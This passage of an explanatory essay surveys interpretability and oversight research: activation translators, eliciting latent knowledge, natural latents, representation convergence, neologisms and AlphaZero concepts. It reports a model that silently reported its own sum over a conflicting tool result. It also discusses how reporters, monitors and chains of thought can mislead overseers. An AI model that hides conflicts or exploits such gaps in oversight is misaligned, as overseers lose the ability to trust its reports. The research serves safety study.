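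The result is impressive because neither the translator's training examples nor the agent's tools included the invented study. However, the verbaliser started as a copy of the altered target, so its weights already held the knowledge. The translator also had to read the right layer. A translator that read activations two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned specific biases but never reward models. When agents could search only the documents from the first stage of training, they did well without translations, and adding translations did not improve their results.

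A success rate of 12% to 15% also means most investigations failed. A rate this low may be acceptable in an audit, where a company can run many agents and check whatever they report, but it would be a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

### Whether a description can be wrong and still score well

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object to the training objective. They argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, and that a false description can also contain this information.

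At the shop, the verbaliser might write "good code quality" whenever it receives the wave-through pattern, and the reconstructor would learn to turn that phrase back into the pattern. The reconstruction could be perfect, but the overseer would be as wrong as when she mislabelled feature 20,930.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a related problem, a private code between the two parts. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the loss didn't grow during training. Condensing a description to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but condensing removes information whether or not there is a code. These results are good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. They don't resolve the problem Šekrst and Geld raise, because a paraphrase preserves a false meaning as well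 as a true one. For example, the reconstructor would recover the wave-through pattern about as reliably from "well-written code" as from "good code quality".

The invented details are a more visible problem. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract the verbaliser's claims and check them against the input. Claims about a passage's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the subject. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

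If a claim doesn't reflect the activation, deleting it should do little harm to the reconstruction. On average, deleting false claims did less harm than deleting true ones, but the results for individual claims were too noisy to reliably identify the false ones.

Bazzani and Mossing tried correcting the verbaliser directly. In a short final stage of training, an AI judge rewarded claims that the input supported and penalised those it contradicted. Accuracy improved substantially, with little loss on most other tests. When they used the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first recovers source text from the activation, then has a separate model answer questions about that text, which a person can inspect. It recovered up to 9.3 percentage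 points more of the details than the best competing method.

All these checks compare a description with the target's input text. An overseer mostly wants to know about the target's motives and beliefs, which no input text can confirm. A translator that has learned not to make up names and dates might still make up motives.

The warm start adds to this worry. Its prompt asks Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine the thoughts of a language model it can't observe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases, which they didn't study carefully. To limit these biases, they mostly used ordinary text instead of conversations with an assistant, so Opus 4.5 would have less reason to guess at an assistant's intentions. The summaries' style of short paragraphs with topic headings persisted through the rest of training, so some of their assumptions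 may have too. If the verbaliser writes that a model is "trying to avoid detection", the phrase may partly reflect how Opus 4.5 expects such models to think.

The translations can nevertheless contain information that is hard to get otherwise. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who wrote essays in English. It was more accurate when it read translations of its own activations than when it read the essays. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, translated the difference between a model's activations before and after it learned to conceal a word, and recovered the word in most cases.

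Explaining why a model acted has proved harder. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with a mark beside a wrong option. When it answered wrongly, they removed the mark to see whether the answer changed, then asked a judge to predict the result from a translation. Neither longer training nor a translator that read many layers at once helped much. Bazzani and Mossing also cite an experiment in which translations and several similar methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour. They suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. The shop's overseer needs that information to know whether the same change from a newcomer would have passed.

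### Human language as a second bottleneck

Translation only partly avoids the choice between human and native concepts. The target model can compute in its native concepts, so it loses no accuracy, but the overseer reads only what the verbaliser could express in under 500 tokens of existing English words.

At 16.6 bits per token, 500 tokens can carry at most about 8,300 bits, roughly a sixteenth of the nominal size of a large activation. Even if much of the activation is redundant, the verbaliser has to select what to mention, and its reward favours whatever helps to reconstruct the activation.

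This bottleneck lets through much more than a list of named concepts would, because sentences can combine familiar ideas into new ones. For example, no single word means "the sort of thing reviewers here wave through", but that phrase describes the pattern quite well. The lack of a single word for a pattern therefore isn't necessarily a problem.

When no short combination of familiar ideas captures a native concept, the verbaliser has to approximate it. The reconstructor, which began as a copy of the target, may recover the concept from a hint that a person would read differently. The FVE therefore measures how well one version of the model interprets another's descriptions, and a high score doesn't guarantee that a person would interpret them the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model can't put some of its information into words. A model with an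 implanted backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, may be unable to name the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

A translation also differs from a concept bottleneck in that it plays no part in producing the answer. A bottleneck computes its answer from the concept scores, so changing a score changes the answer. With a translation, the target's verdict is the same whether the text is right, wrong or missing. To correct the model through the text, the overseer would have to edit the description, rebuild the activation from it and put the change back into the network, as the researchers did with the rabbit.

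### From audits to monitors

Anthropic has used these translators mainly in audits, where investigators can check the findings. In one case, Opus 4.6 had calculated a sum as 491, but a tool rigged by the researchers returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Translations suggested that it had relied on an answer it calculated in advance. The translations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy, but not that it had planned to deceive. They then traced the computation with a separate method based on sparse autoencoders, which confirmed the early calculation.

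Monitoring a model in use allows much less time for each case. Translating every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens of description. One way to reduce this is to average the activations over a stretch of text and translate the average. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging helped to detect invented facts, because signs of invention appeared throughout the invented passage. But it made a secret word harder to recover, because the word showed up mainly at the start of the model's turn. Whoever runs the monitor would have to choose how much text to average before knowing which kind of problem to look for.

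Despite these limits, Anthropic wants to improve and deploy monitors that read activations directly. In December 2026, Lindsey said this had become more urgent, citing Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example. It is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text may miss more. But Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider the existing methods reliable enough to be the main defence.

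A rough calculation shows how reliable a monitor would need to be in that role. Suppose one session in 10,000 involves serious misbehaviour, and a monitor catches 90% of such sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million sessions, it would raise 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. People could investigate that many alarms if a cheaper check narrowed them down first, but a company couldn't shut down every flagged session automatically. Something else would have to catch the ten sessions the monitor missed.

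## What if a model's concepts have no human counterpart?

Researchers noticed the invented chronicle in a translation about Korean history because they could read the original passage. An overseer can't check a translation this way when the model relies on something she doesn't understand. She can train a translator only on cases where she knows the right answer, and it may learn to produce what she would have believed anyway.

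### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the problem using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has a camera and many locks and moving parts. A predictor takes some camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, then predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the sequence with the best-rated video.

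Some plans earn a top rating without keeping the diamond safe, such as replacing it with a convincing fake or making the camera show an old recording. People who watch the predicted video can't detect either trick. But to predict the video correctly in the second case, the predictor must infer that the camera would show a recording, so its activations must contain this fact in some form. Christiano and colleagues call such facts latent knowledge.

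"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers adding a reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The predictor must stay about as accurate and as fast as before. Making the predictor work in human concepts, as a concept bottleneck does, would therefore count as a solution only if it barely reduced accuracy or speed.

### Two reporters with the same score

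Christiano and colleagues represent both the predictor's and the person's understanding as a Bayes net, a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the person might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag".

A direct translator searches the predictor's variables for the diamond and reports the corresponding value in human terms. A human simulator uses only the planned actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that belief.

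| What happens | What people conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | In the room | In the room | In the room |
| A thief carries it out in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief covers the lens with a crooked photograph, then takes it | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief feeds the camera a perfect recording, then takes it | In the room | Gone | In the room |

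Suppose people label 10,000 videos of the kinds in the top three rows. Both reporters get all 10,000 right, so training on these labels doesn't favor either. If people mislabel 50 of the videos, the simulator copies their mistakes and still matches 100% of the labels, while the translator matches only 99.5%.

The system searches for the plan with the best rating, so it can find one that produces a perfect recording even if such plans are very rare. If every honest plan leaves some risk of a visible theft and one plan in a million guarantees a perfect recording, the search will favour that plan. A human simulator would do nothing to prevent this. At the online shop, whenever a reviewer would have missed the fault, it would report that logging out ends the customer's session.

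### Why simplicity may favour the wrong reporter

Neural networks often learn simple solutions, and developers can strengthen this tendency by penalising complexity during training. This seems to favour the direct translator, because it needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person understands the world.

However, the simulator's size depends on the people it models, while the translator's size depends on the predictor. Suppose the simulator needs 10 million numbers to specify how a person interprets events, and the translator has to define 1,000 human concepts in the predictor's terms. If each definition takes 2,000 numbers, the translator needs 2 million and is simpler than the simulator. If a more advanced predictor uses less familiar concepts, each definition might take 50,000 numbers, so the translator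 would need 50 million while the simulator would still need 10 million. A reporter that answers questions only about diamonds would need fewer definitions, but Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit on how complicated even one definition could become.

The translator grows because of ontology mismatch, where a model's concepts don't correspond neatly to those of its overseers. A predictor might represent a room as atoms, so that even counting the people in it takes a complicated calculation. It might also use higher-level concepts than people do, forecasting how an opinion spreads without representing any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where the model's patterns are neither higher- nor lower-level versions of human concepts and may have no short explanation.

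A penalty on computing time has a similar problem, because translating from a huge set of variables can take longer than simulating a person. But the translator can save time by reusing conclusions the predictor has already reached. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a hard enough training set would make this advantage decisive, and they considered this approach more promising than a penalty on complexity.

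### Two remedies and their counterexamples

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" tests proposals on paper by looking for a single coherent case in which each would fail. This standard is demanding because the aim is a method that works however capable models become. A counterexample shows that a bad reporter could emerge, but not that it is likely to.

One proposal changes the training data by having a person operate the vault, try to deceive the observers, and then label the video with what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observers check only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates the observers gets the label wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

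The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more careful person, who checks all 100 weaknesses. Its answers match the operator's labels, but it still misses an attack that depends on physics nobody knows. AI assistants might teach people some of that physics. But training a network to find useful patterns may take far fewer resources than explaining them scientifically, even with automated help. If so, people would still be unable to understand some attacks.

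Another proposal uses the order of the predictor's computations. The predictor produces its predicted video last, and a human simulator needs that video to answer. A direct translator can answer earlier, once the predictor has determined that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalising a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late, as well as for the reporter's own computation.

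The penalty fails if the predictor can work out what people will believe before it works out what is true. Suppose a thief rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, then decides whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, people will believe the diamond is safe whatever he decides. A reporter could answer "in the room" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. This reporter can sometimes answer earlier than the direct translator, so the penalty favours it over the translator.

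The Alignment Research Center later ran a contest for further ideas. Some entries tried to recognise a simulator by checking whether it helped to predict people's answers in other tasks. *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample, a scrambled simulator that does badly on those tasks and is very hard to unscramble. In the original report, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

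### Experiments with models that know the right answer

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built a small version of the problem by training language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, the models learned to accept a sum for Bob if its first digit was one too high. The researchers trained eight models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 altered models.

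The researchers then trained linear probes on the activations from Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. This imitates an overseer who can label only easy cases and has to rely on her probe when the model answers falsely. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer was also the answer the model would give, so a probe could fit the training labels by learning to predict either one. Only a probe that had learned to detect truth would still work for Bob, because one that predicted the model's answer would repeat his mistakes.

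The best method scored 0.79 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct labels for Alice scored 0.87. The best method therefore recovered about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 89% when the questions were no harder than those in its training. Probes worked best in the middle layers. In later layers, their outputs sometimes matched the model's false answers. A detector trained without any examples of false answers looked for unusual combinations of probe readings across the layers. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95.

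These results make it less likely that probes always end up as human simulators. But the questions covered subjects for which people already have concepts, such as arithmetic, the locations of cities and whether reviews were positive. Most of the models had also learned their false answers through a form of training that changes few effective parameters. When the researchers adjusted all the weights instead, the best method's recovery fell from 76% to 69% in a matched comparison. Bob's errors also followed short rules, so the probes were not tested against a rich model of a person's beliefs.

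Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, used a model that hints at a secret word without stating it, like the one in the tests of activation oracles. They recovered the word both with interpretability tools and with methods that didn't look inside the model. Because the secret was an ordinary word, they didn't have to interpret an unfamiliar concept.

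More recent work questions what truth probes measure. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answers, then tracked the unchanged probe's readings as the user replied. In one Qwen model, the readings moved with whichever answer the model kept, which suggests the probe depended partly on the model's current answer rather than a fixed belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that such probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

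Researchers need to know the truth to score a probe. For instance, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant, and discards questions where the assistant disagrees with the reference answer. This makes the labels reliable, but it also removes any question where the model is right and the reference answer is wrong. The experiments therefore can't show how a probe would perform on knowledge that people lack.

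### Natural abstractions

A severe mismatch may never arise if good predictors tend to learn the same concepts. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the structure of the world makes some summaries much more useful than others, so a wide range of minds will learn roughly the same ones. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that babies can learn a word from a few examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every conceivable meaning. Wentworth and Lorell also note that neural networks seem to contain many concepts people recognise, and that researchers can sometimes merge separately trained networks.

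They went on to prove when one agent's concept must be expressible in another's terms. A latent variable, written Λ, is something an agent uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. For two observations X₁ and X₂, Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Mediation means that Λ explains everything the observations have in common. Once an agent knows Λ, learning X₁ gives it no more information about X₂. H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty in bits, so redundancy means that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ.

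Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two distant portions of gas in a sealed container. An observer can work out the temperature from either one. Once she knows it, knowing how the molecules move in one portion doesn't help her infer how they move in the other.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about both portions, and each uses latent variables that satisfy mediation. Bob's variables may look nothing like temperature, but they account for all the information the two portions share. That information includes the temperature, so anyone who knows the values of Bob's variables can calculate the temperature.

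Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that under these assumptions natural latents are the only concepts with guaranteed translations. Bob could use the full state of either portion as his latent variable. Alice can therefore be sure that Bob's variables determine her concept, whatever he uses, only if the concept can be worked out from each portion alone, which is redundancy.

For oversight, Alice can be the overseer and Bob the model. Only the overseer's concept has to be natural, and the model can have any number of unfamiliar concepts. If the model's variables explain what the observations have in common, and it agrees with the overseer about the probabilities of those observations, then a direct translation of her concept exists. But the theorem doesn't show how complicated that translation is or how to find it, so training could still produce a human simulator.

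The result also holds when the conditions are only approximately true. In one example, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does it again. The two batches nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, knowing one batch's result leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the other's. From this, Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the coin's bias determines Carol's result to within about 0.12 bits.

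An average can hide the cases an overseer cares about. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are footage from two cameras in the vault. Normally, either one reveals whether the diamond is there. If a thief feeds recordings to both, neither does, so redundancy no longer holds exactly. But if one in 1,000 videos showing a diamond is fake, the average uncertainty about whether the diamond is there, given such a video, is only about 0.011 bits. An approximate guarantee that allows this much uncertainty can hold even if the translation is wrong in every successful theft. A sensor that the thief can't deceive would help, but an overseer who had one would hardly need the translation.

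### Measuring convergence between models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that as neural networks improve, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The paper suggests this happens because fewer representations work well as a model has to do more tasks, and because larger networks are more likely to find the same good solution.

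To compare two networks, they gave both the same items and looked at which items each network placed close together. In the formula below, Nₐ(i) is the set of the k items closest to item i in network A, N_b(i) is the same for network B, and n is the number of items:

score = (1/n) · Σᵢ |Nₐ(i) ∩ N_b(i)| / k

If a photograph of a lighthouse has ten nearest neighbours in each network and three are the same, it scores 0.3. The final score is the average over all items. The two networks don't need to use the same kind of activations, because the score compares only which items are neighbours.

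Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks had representations more similar to one another. They then gave Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, and measured the average share of each item's nearest neighbours that a vision model and a language model had in common. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16. With 1,000 items and ten neighbours per item, unrelated networks would score about 10/999, or 0.01, so 0.16 would be far above chance, but it would also mean that more than eight of every ten neighbours differed on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was mostly noise or reflected major differences.

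*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that several measures of similarity between networks rise with the networks' size, even when the networks have nothing in common. One reason is that activations with more numbers offer more opportunities for chance correlations. Another is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. That means 144 comparisons for two 12-layer networks and 2,304 for two 48-layer networks, so the best match between deeper networks is more likely to be a fluke.

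They corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling the items, so that each caption belonged to the wrong image, and rerunning the whole search each time. If the real score is 0.30 and a high score for shuffled data is 0.20, the corrected score is (0.30 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 0.125. After this correction, measures that compare the overall arrangement of items showed little sign of convergence. There was still significant agreement between networks on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

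*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixed up two differences. The neighbour score was local and ignored exact distances, while the measures that lost their trend were global and depended on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that also ignores exact distances. It finds the shortest set of links that joins all the items in each network, then calculates the share of links that the two networks have in common. This measure also showed convergence in larger models after correction. When distances also had to match closely, agreement weakened both locally and globally.

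There is fairly good evidence that large models increasingly treat the same things as related, and weaker evidence that they match on how closely related those things are. This difference matters when an overseer has to set a cutoff. Two models might both place the login change near other changes to user accounts but differ on how close it is to known security faults.

### Translation without matched examples, and comparisons with people

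If two networks arranged concepts in exactly the same pattern, it might be possible to translate between them without a dictionary. Suppose "harbour" is close to "boat", "boat" is close to "sail", and all three are far from "piano". Enough relations like these could be used to match points in one network to points in the other. Huh and colleagues suggest that shared structure may explain why systems have learned to translate between languages, or between types of image, without matched pairs. They also describe an experiment that joined the part of one system that encodes English to the part of another that produces French, without training a layer to connect them.

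This might help with the missing labels in the diamond problem, but only if the pattern of relations is distinctive. If a genuine diamond and a perfect fake have almost the same neighbours, a method that only matches patterns could swap them and still appear to fit well.

Huh and colleagues also review comparisons between models and people. Vision networks partly resemble activity in the brain, and their judgements of which images look alike often match people's, even when they weren't trained for this. Models trained only on text represent the relations between colours much as people perceive them. Brains and networks may develop similar representations because they solve similar problems. But Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often try to imitate human abilities, so today's models may resemble people more than other possible AI systems would.

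There is also a philosophical objection to reading these scores as evidence of shared concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the methods used to support the hypothesis can't solve the disjunction problem, the problem of telling whether a representation stands for one thing or for a wider class that activates it in the same way. A pattern that is active for every diamond in the test images might mean "diamond" or "diamond or convincing fake". If two networks both have the wider concept, their patterns will match perfectly, but an overseer who labels the concept "diamond" will be wrong.

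*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic account of why. It argues that representations can't converge on the events behind the observations, because those events aren't themselves a representation. An overseer can use the alignment without knowing why it occurs, although a convincing explanation would help her predict whether it will last.

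### Objects, intentions and new science

The case for shared concepts is strongest for everyday objects. A predictor can identify a chair from many separate observations, such as views from different angles, views at different times and different people's descriptions, which is roughly what redundancy requires. Researchers can also check labels for such concepts against the world. We can therefore reasonably expect a capable model to have something close to "diamond" and "room", though the modest scores between vision and language models suggest that the match will be imperfect in borderline cases.

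Intentions leave fewer separate traces. Two programmers could submit the same forty lines that leave a customer's session open, one through carelessness and the other so that he can exploit it later. A reviewer couldn't tell from the code which programmer was which. Other evidence, such as a private message, might reveal the intention, but an intention revealed by only one observation isn't redundant and has no guaranteed translation. The same applies to a model's intentions, which is one reason to be cautious when a natural language autoencoder attributes a motive.

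Values raise a further difficulty, because two people can agree about everything that will happen and still disagree about whether it is harmful. The natural latents theorem covers only concepts that explain observations, so it doesn't imply that a model will share anyone's idea of harm. Measurements based on photographs and captions don't show this either. Huh and colleagues note that the belief in freedom of speech is easy to write down but hard to show in an image, and they expect two models to align only as far as their inputs contain the same information. A model could learn a lot about values from text, but a human simulator would also learn to say what people say about them.

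Christiano and colleagues largely set these questions aside. They limit their problem to plain facts about the world, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and hope that people who can learn such facts can judge outcomes for themselves. Someone would still have to decide which facts to ask about.

The theorem implies that if an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, we can calculate its natural latents from any new theory that explains what those parts have in common. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Newtonian gravity, which general relativity has to reproduce in the right circumstances. But a new theory may predict things that the old one got wrong. The two then disagree about the observations, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that people can express the new theory's concepts in their own terms.

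Comparing people with models reveals little about concepts that only the models have. Models could even become harder for people to understand as they converge, if the better ones all learn a useful pattern that people lack. Huh and colleagues also expect less convergence in specialised systems, such as those that predict protein structure.

An overseer may not need to understand every new concept, though. She can learn that the diamond is gone without understanding the physics the thief used, provided the reporter is a direct translator. But she would need to understand the physics to repair the vault or think of new questions to ask.

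## Can people learn concepts from a machine?

An overseer who lacks one of the model's concepts could try to learn it. She would then not need the model to work in her terms or have its concept translated into them. People often learn concepts from each other this way. For example, a chess beginner who learns that a "fork" is a move that attacks two pieces at once will notice forks she would have missed. Researchers have tried to help people learn concepts from machines by coining words for a model's patterns and by teaching those patterns to experts through examples.

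### What a new word is for

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people can't understand AI with the words they already have and should develop new words, or neologisms. A new word could name a machine concept for people to learn or a human concept to teach the machine.

One of their reasons is that familiar words encourage people to see what they expect. The overseer who labelled feature 20,930 "good code quality" had little reason to keep investigating it. If she had called it "dremmish", the label would have reminded her that she didn't yet know what the feature meant.

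They also consider the objection that we don't need new words because a long description can replace any missing one. They accept that this may be possible but think it would be too cumbersome. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe a house every time, and couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". The shop's overseer can manage without a word for the wave-through pattern, but she would want one if she had to discuss how it interacts with five other patterns that each took a paragraph to describe.

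A useful word is neither too detailed nor too general. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would hardly ever apply again, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys almost nothing. Explanations of AI can fail in the same two ways. A full record of a network's arithmetic is too detailed to reuse, and saying that a chess program sometimes gives up pieces for a better position is too general to predict its next move.

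The learner also has to be able to grasp the concept with help, even if she couldn't have found it alone. This may be the hardest condition to meet as models improve. People can name a concept that is far beyond their understanding, but as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, naming a concept doesn't explain it.

### Teaching a model a new word

A language model starts by looking up each token in a table that gives it a list of numbers, called an embedding. To add a word, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added one row to this table and froze the rest of the model. They took ordinary questions, added "Give me a ___ answer" with the new word in the blank, and paired each question with an answer that showed the concept they wanted. Training then adjusted only the new row. In the simplest version, it minimises

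loss = average of −log p(y | x)

Here x is the question containing the new word, and y is the answer that shows the concept. If the probability of y rises from 0.01 to 0.5, its loss falls from 4.6 to 0.7. The researchers got better results from a loss that also compares y with the model's usual answer.

The researchers taught Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, seven words this way, for concepts including very short answers, flattery and wrong answers. They used 2,100 examples for each word. When they asked the model what each word meant, it had never seen a definition. For the word trained on wrong answers, Gemma wrote that such answers were "like a digital shrug, a refusal to engage fully with the question".

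To test a definition, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the new word and checked whether the model behaved the same way. The score was the share of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples that the prompt closed. For instance, Gemma normally wrote 42.9 sentences per answer, and the training examples for the single-sentence word averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, bringing answers down to about two sentences.

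| What the prompt contained | Average share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| The new word | 92% |
| A long definition | 83% |
| The model's first synonym | 25% |
| The best of its synonyms | 39% |

The long definitions came from twelve questions about each word, which a stronger model condensed into one instruction. They did well on average, but not for every word. One word, which made Gemma use "like" very often, closed 103% of the gap, while its definition closed only 32%.

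A high score doesn't guarantee a good definition, either. The definition for wrong answers, an instruction to reply with random words, cut-off sentences or misspellings, closed 127% of the gap. A model that follows this instruction will certainly give wrong answers, but so would one that writes fluent, plausible falsehoods, and the score doesn't show which of these the new word produces.

People already had all seven concepts, so the researchers could tell whether a definition was right. In a harder test, they trained a word on answers to which Google's Gemini model assigned a higher probability than a reference answer, a property with no obvious human description. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt contained the word, compared with 28% when it contained five examples instead. This experiment measured how well the word controlled Gemma but did not test whether Gemma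 could explain the word.

The method would be useful to an overseer because she can collect examples without knowing what they have in common. At the shop, she could train a word on the model's mistaken approvals and ask the model what the word means. But the answer might not help, since Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found that a model asked about a new word sometimes invents more new words. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* trains a word on several kinds of question instead of a single request, with the aim of giving the model a fuller grasp of it. Nobody yet knows when a model will be able to describe what it has learned, according to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*.

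### Synonyms that only models recognise

When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the single-sentence word, one of its suggestions was "lack". They thought this suggestion was a failure but tested it anyway. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing about 65% of the gap. Gemma's response to a request for a tiramisu recipe phrased this way was little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat."

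The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they have similar effects on a model although people see no connection between them. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer made Gemma more flattering, and asking for a "tiny" one made it wrong more often, but these effects were weaker, at about a quarter of the gap. Google makes both Gemma and Gemini, so the word may have transferred partly because the two models were trained similarly.

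The argument that a chain of thought is readable assumes that the model uses words roughly as people do. But the word "lack", in an ordinary sentence, affected two models in a way no reader would have predicted, even though nobody had trained either model to hide anything. The word came up in answer to an odd question about an invented term, so the experiment doesn't show how often such words appear in a model's normal reasoning.

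It also shows a weakness in using one model to check another's explanations. "Lack" passes the test when it is put back into the prompt, because the model that reads it responds as intended. A natural language autoencoder has a similar problem, because its reconstructor can recover a concept from words that would mislead a person. If the shop's model wrote "lack" in its reasoning and an AI monitor understood it, the overseer could still misread it. She would do better to test her reading of a word by changing what it seems to describe and checking whether the model's verdict changes.

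### Extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero

People can also learn a concept without having a word for it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, a program that played chess against itself until it was far better than any person. It had never studied human games, so it might have developed ideas that people had missed.

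Before AlphaZero moves, it explores many possible continuations and compares them. The researchers recorded its activations along the continuation it preferred and along a weaker one. They then looked for a direction v that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

z⁺ₜ is the activation t moves into the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in the weaker one. Suppose the preferred positions score 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 along v, and the weaker ones score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Since the preferred positions score higher at each point, v may represent something the plan was meant to increase, such as control of space. For plans meant to avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also favoured directions that used as few of the network's activation values as possible, to leave out irrelevant information.

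To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on Elo, the chess rating scale, so it would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker one.

Next, the researchers checked whether another AI could learn each concept. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Training on a concept's positions helped much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

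They then tested the remaining concepts for novelty. They tried to rebuild each concept's direction twice, once from patterns in AlphaZero's games and once from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error, no matter how many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates survived both filters. A concept that passes this test fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, but some player may already have thought of it.

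### Testing four grandmasters

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
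|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 25% correct to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster made the natural move of developing a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move exposed the black king, which later made a queen sacrifice worthwhile. Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces, but the combination was unfamiliar. A grandmaster described another idea from the same concept as "not natural".

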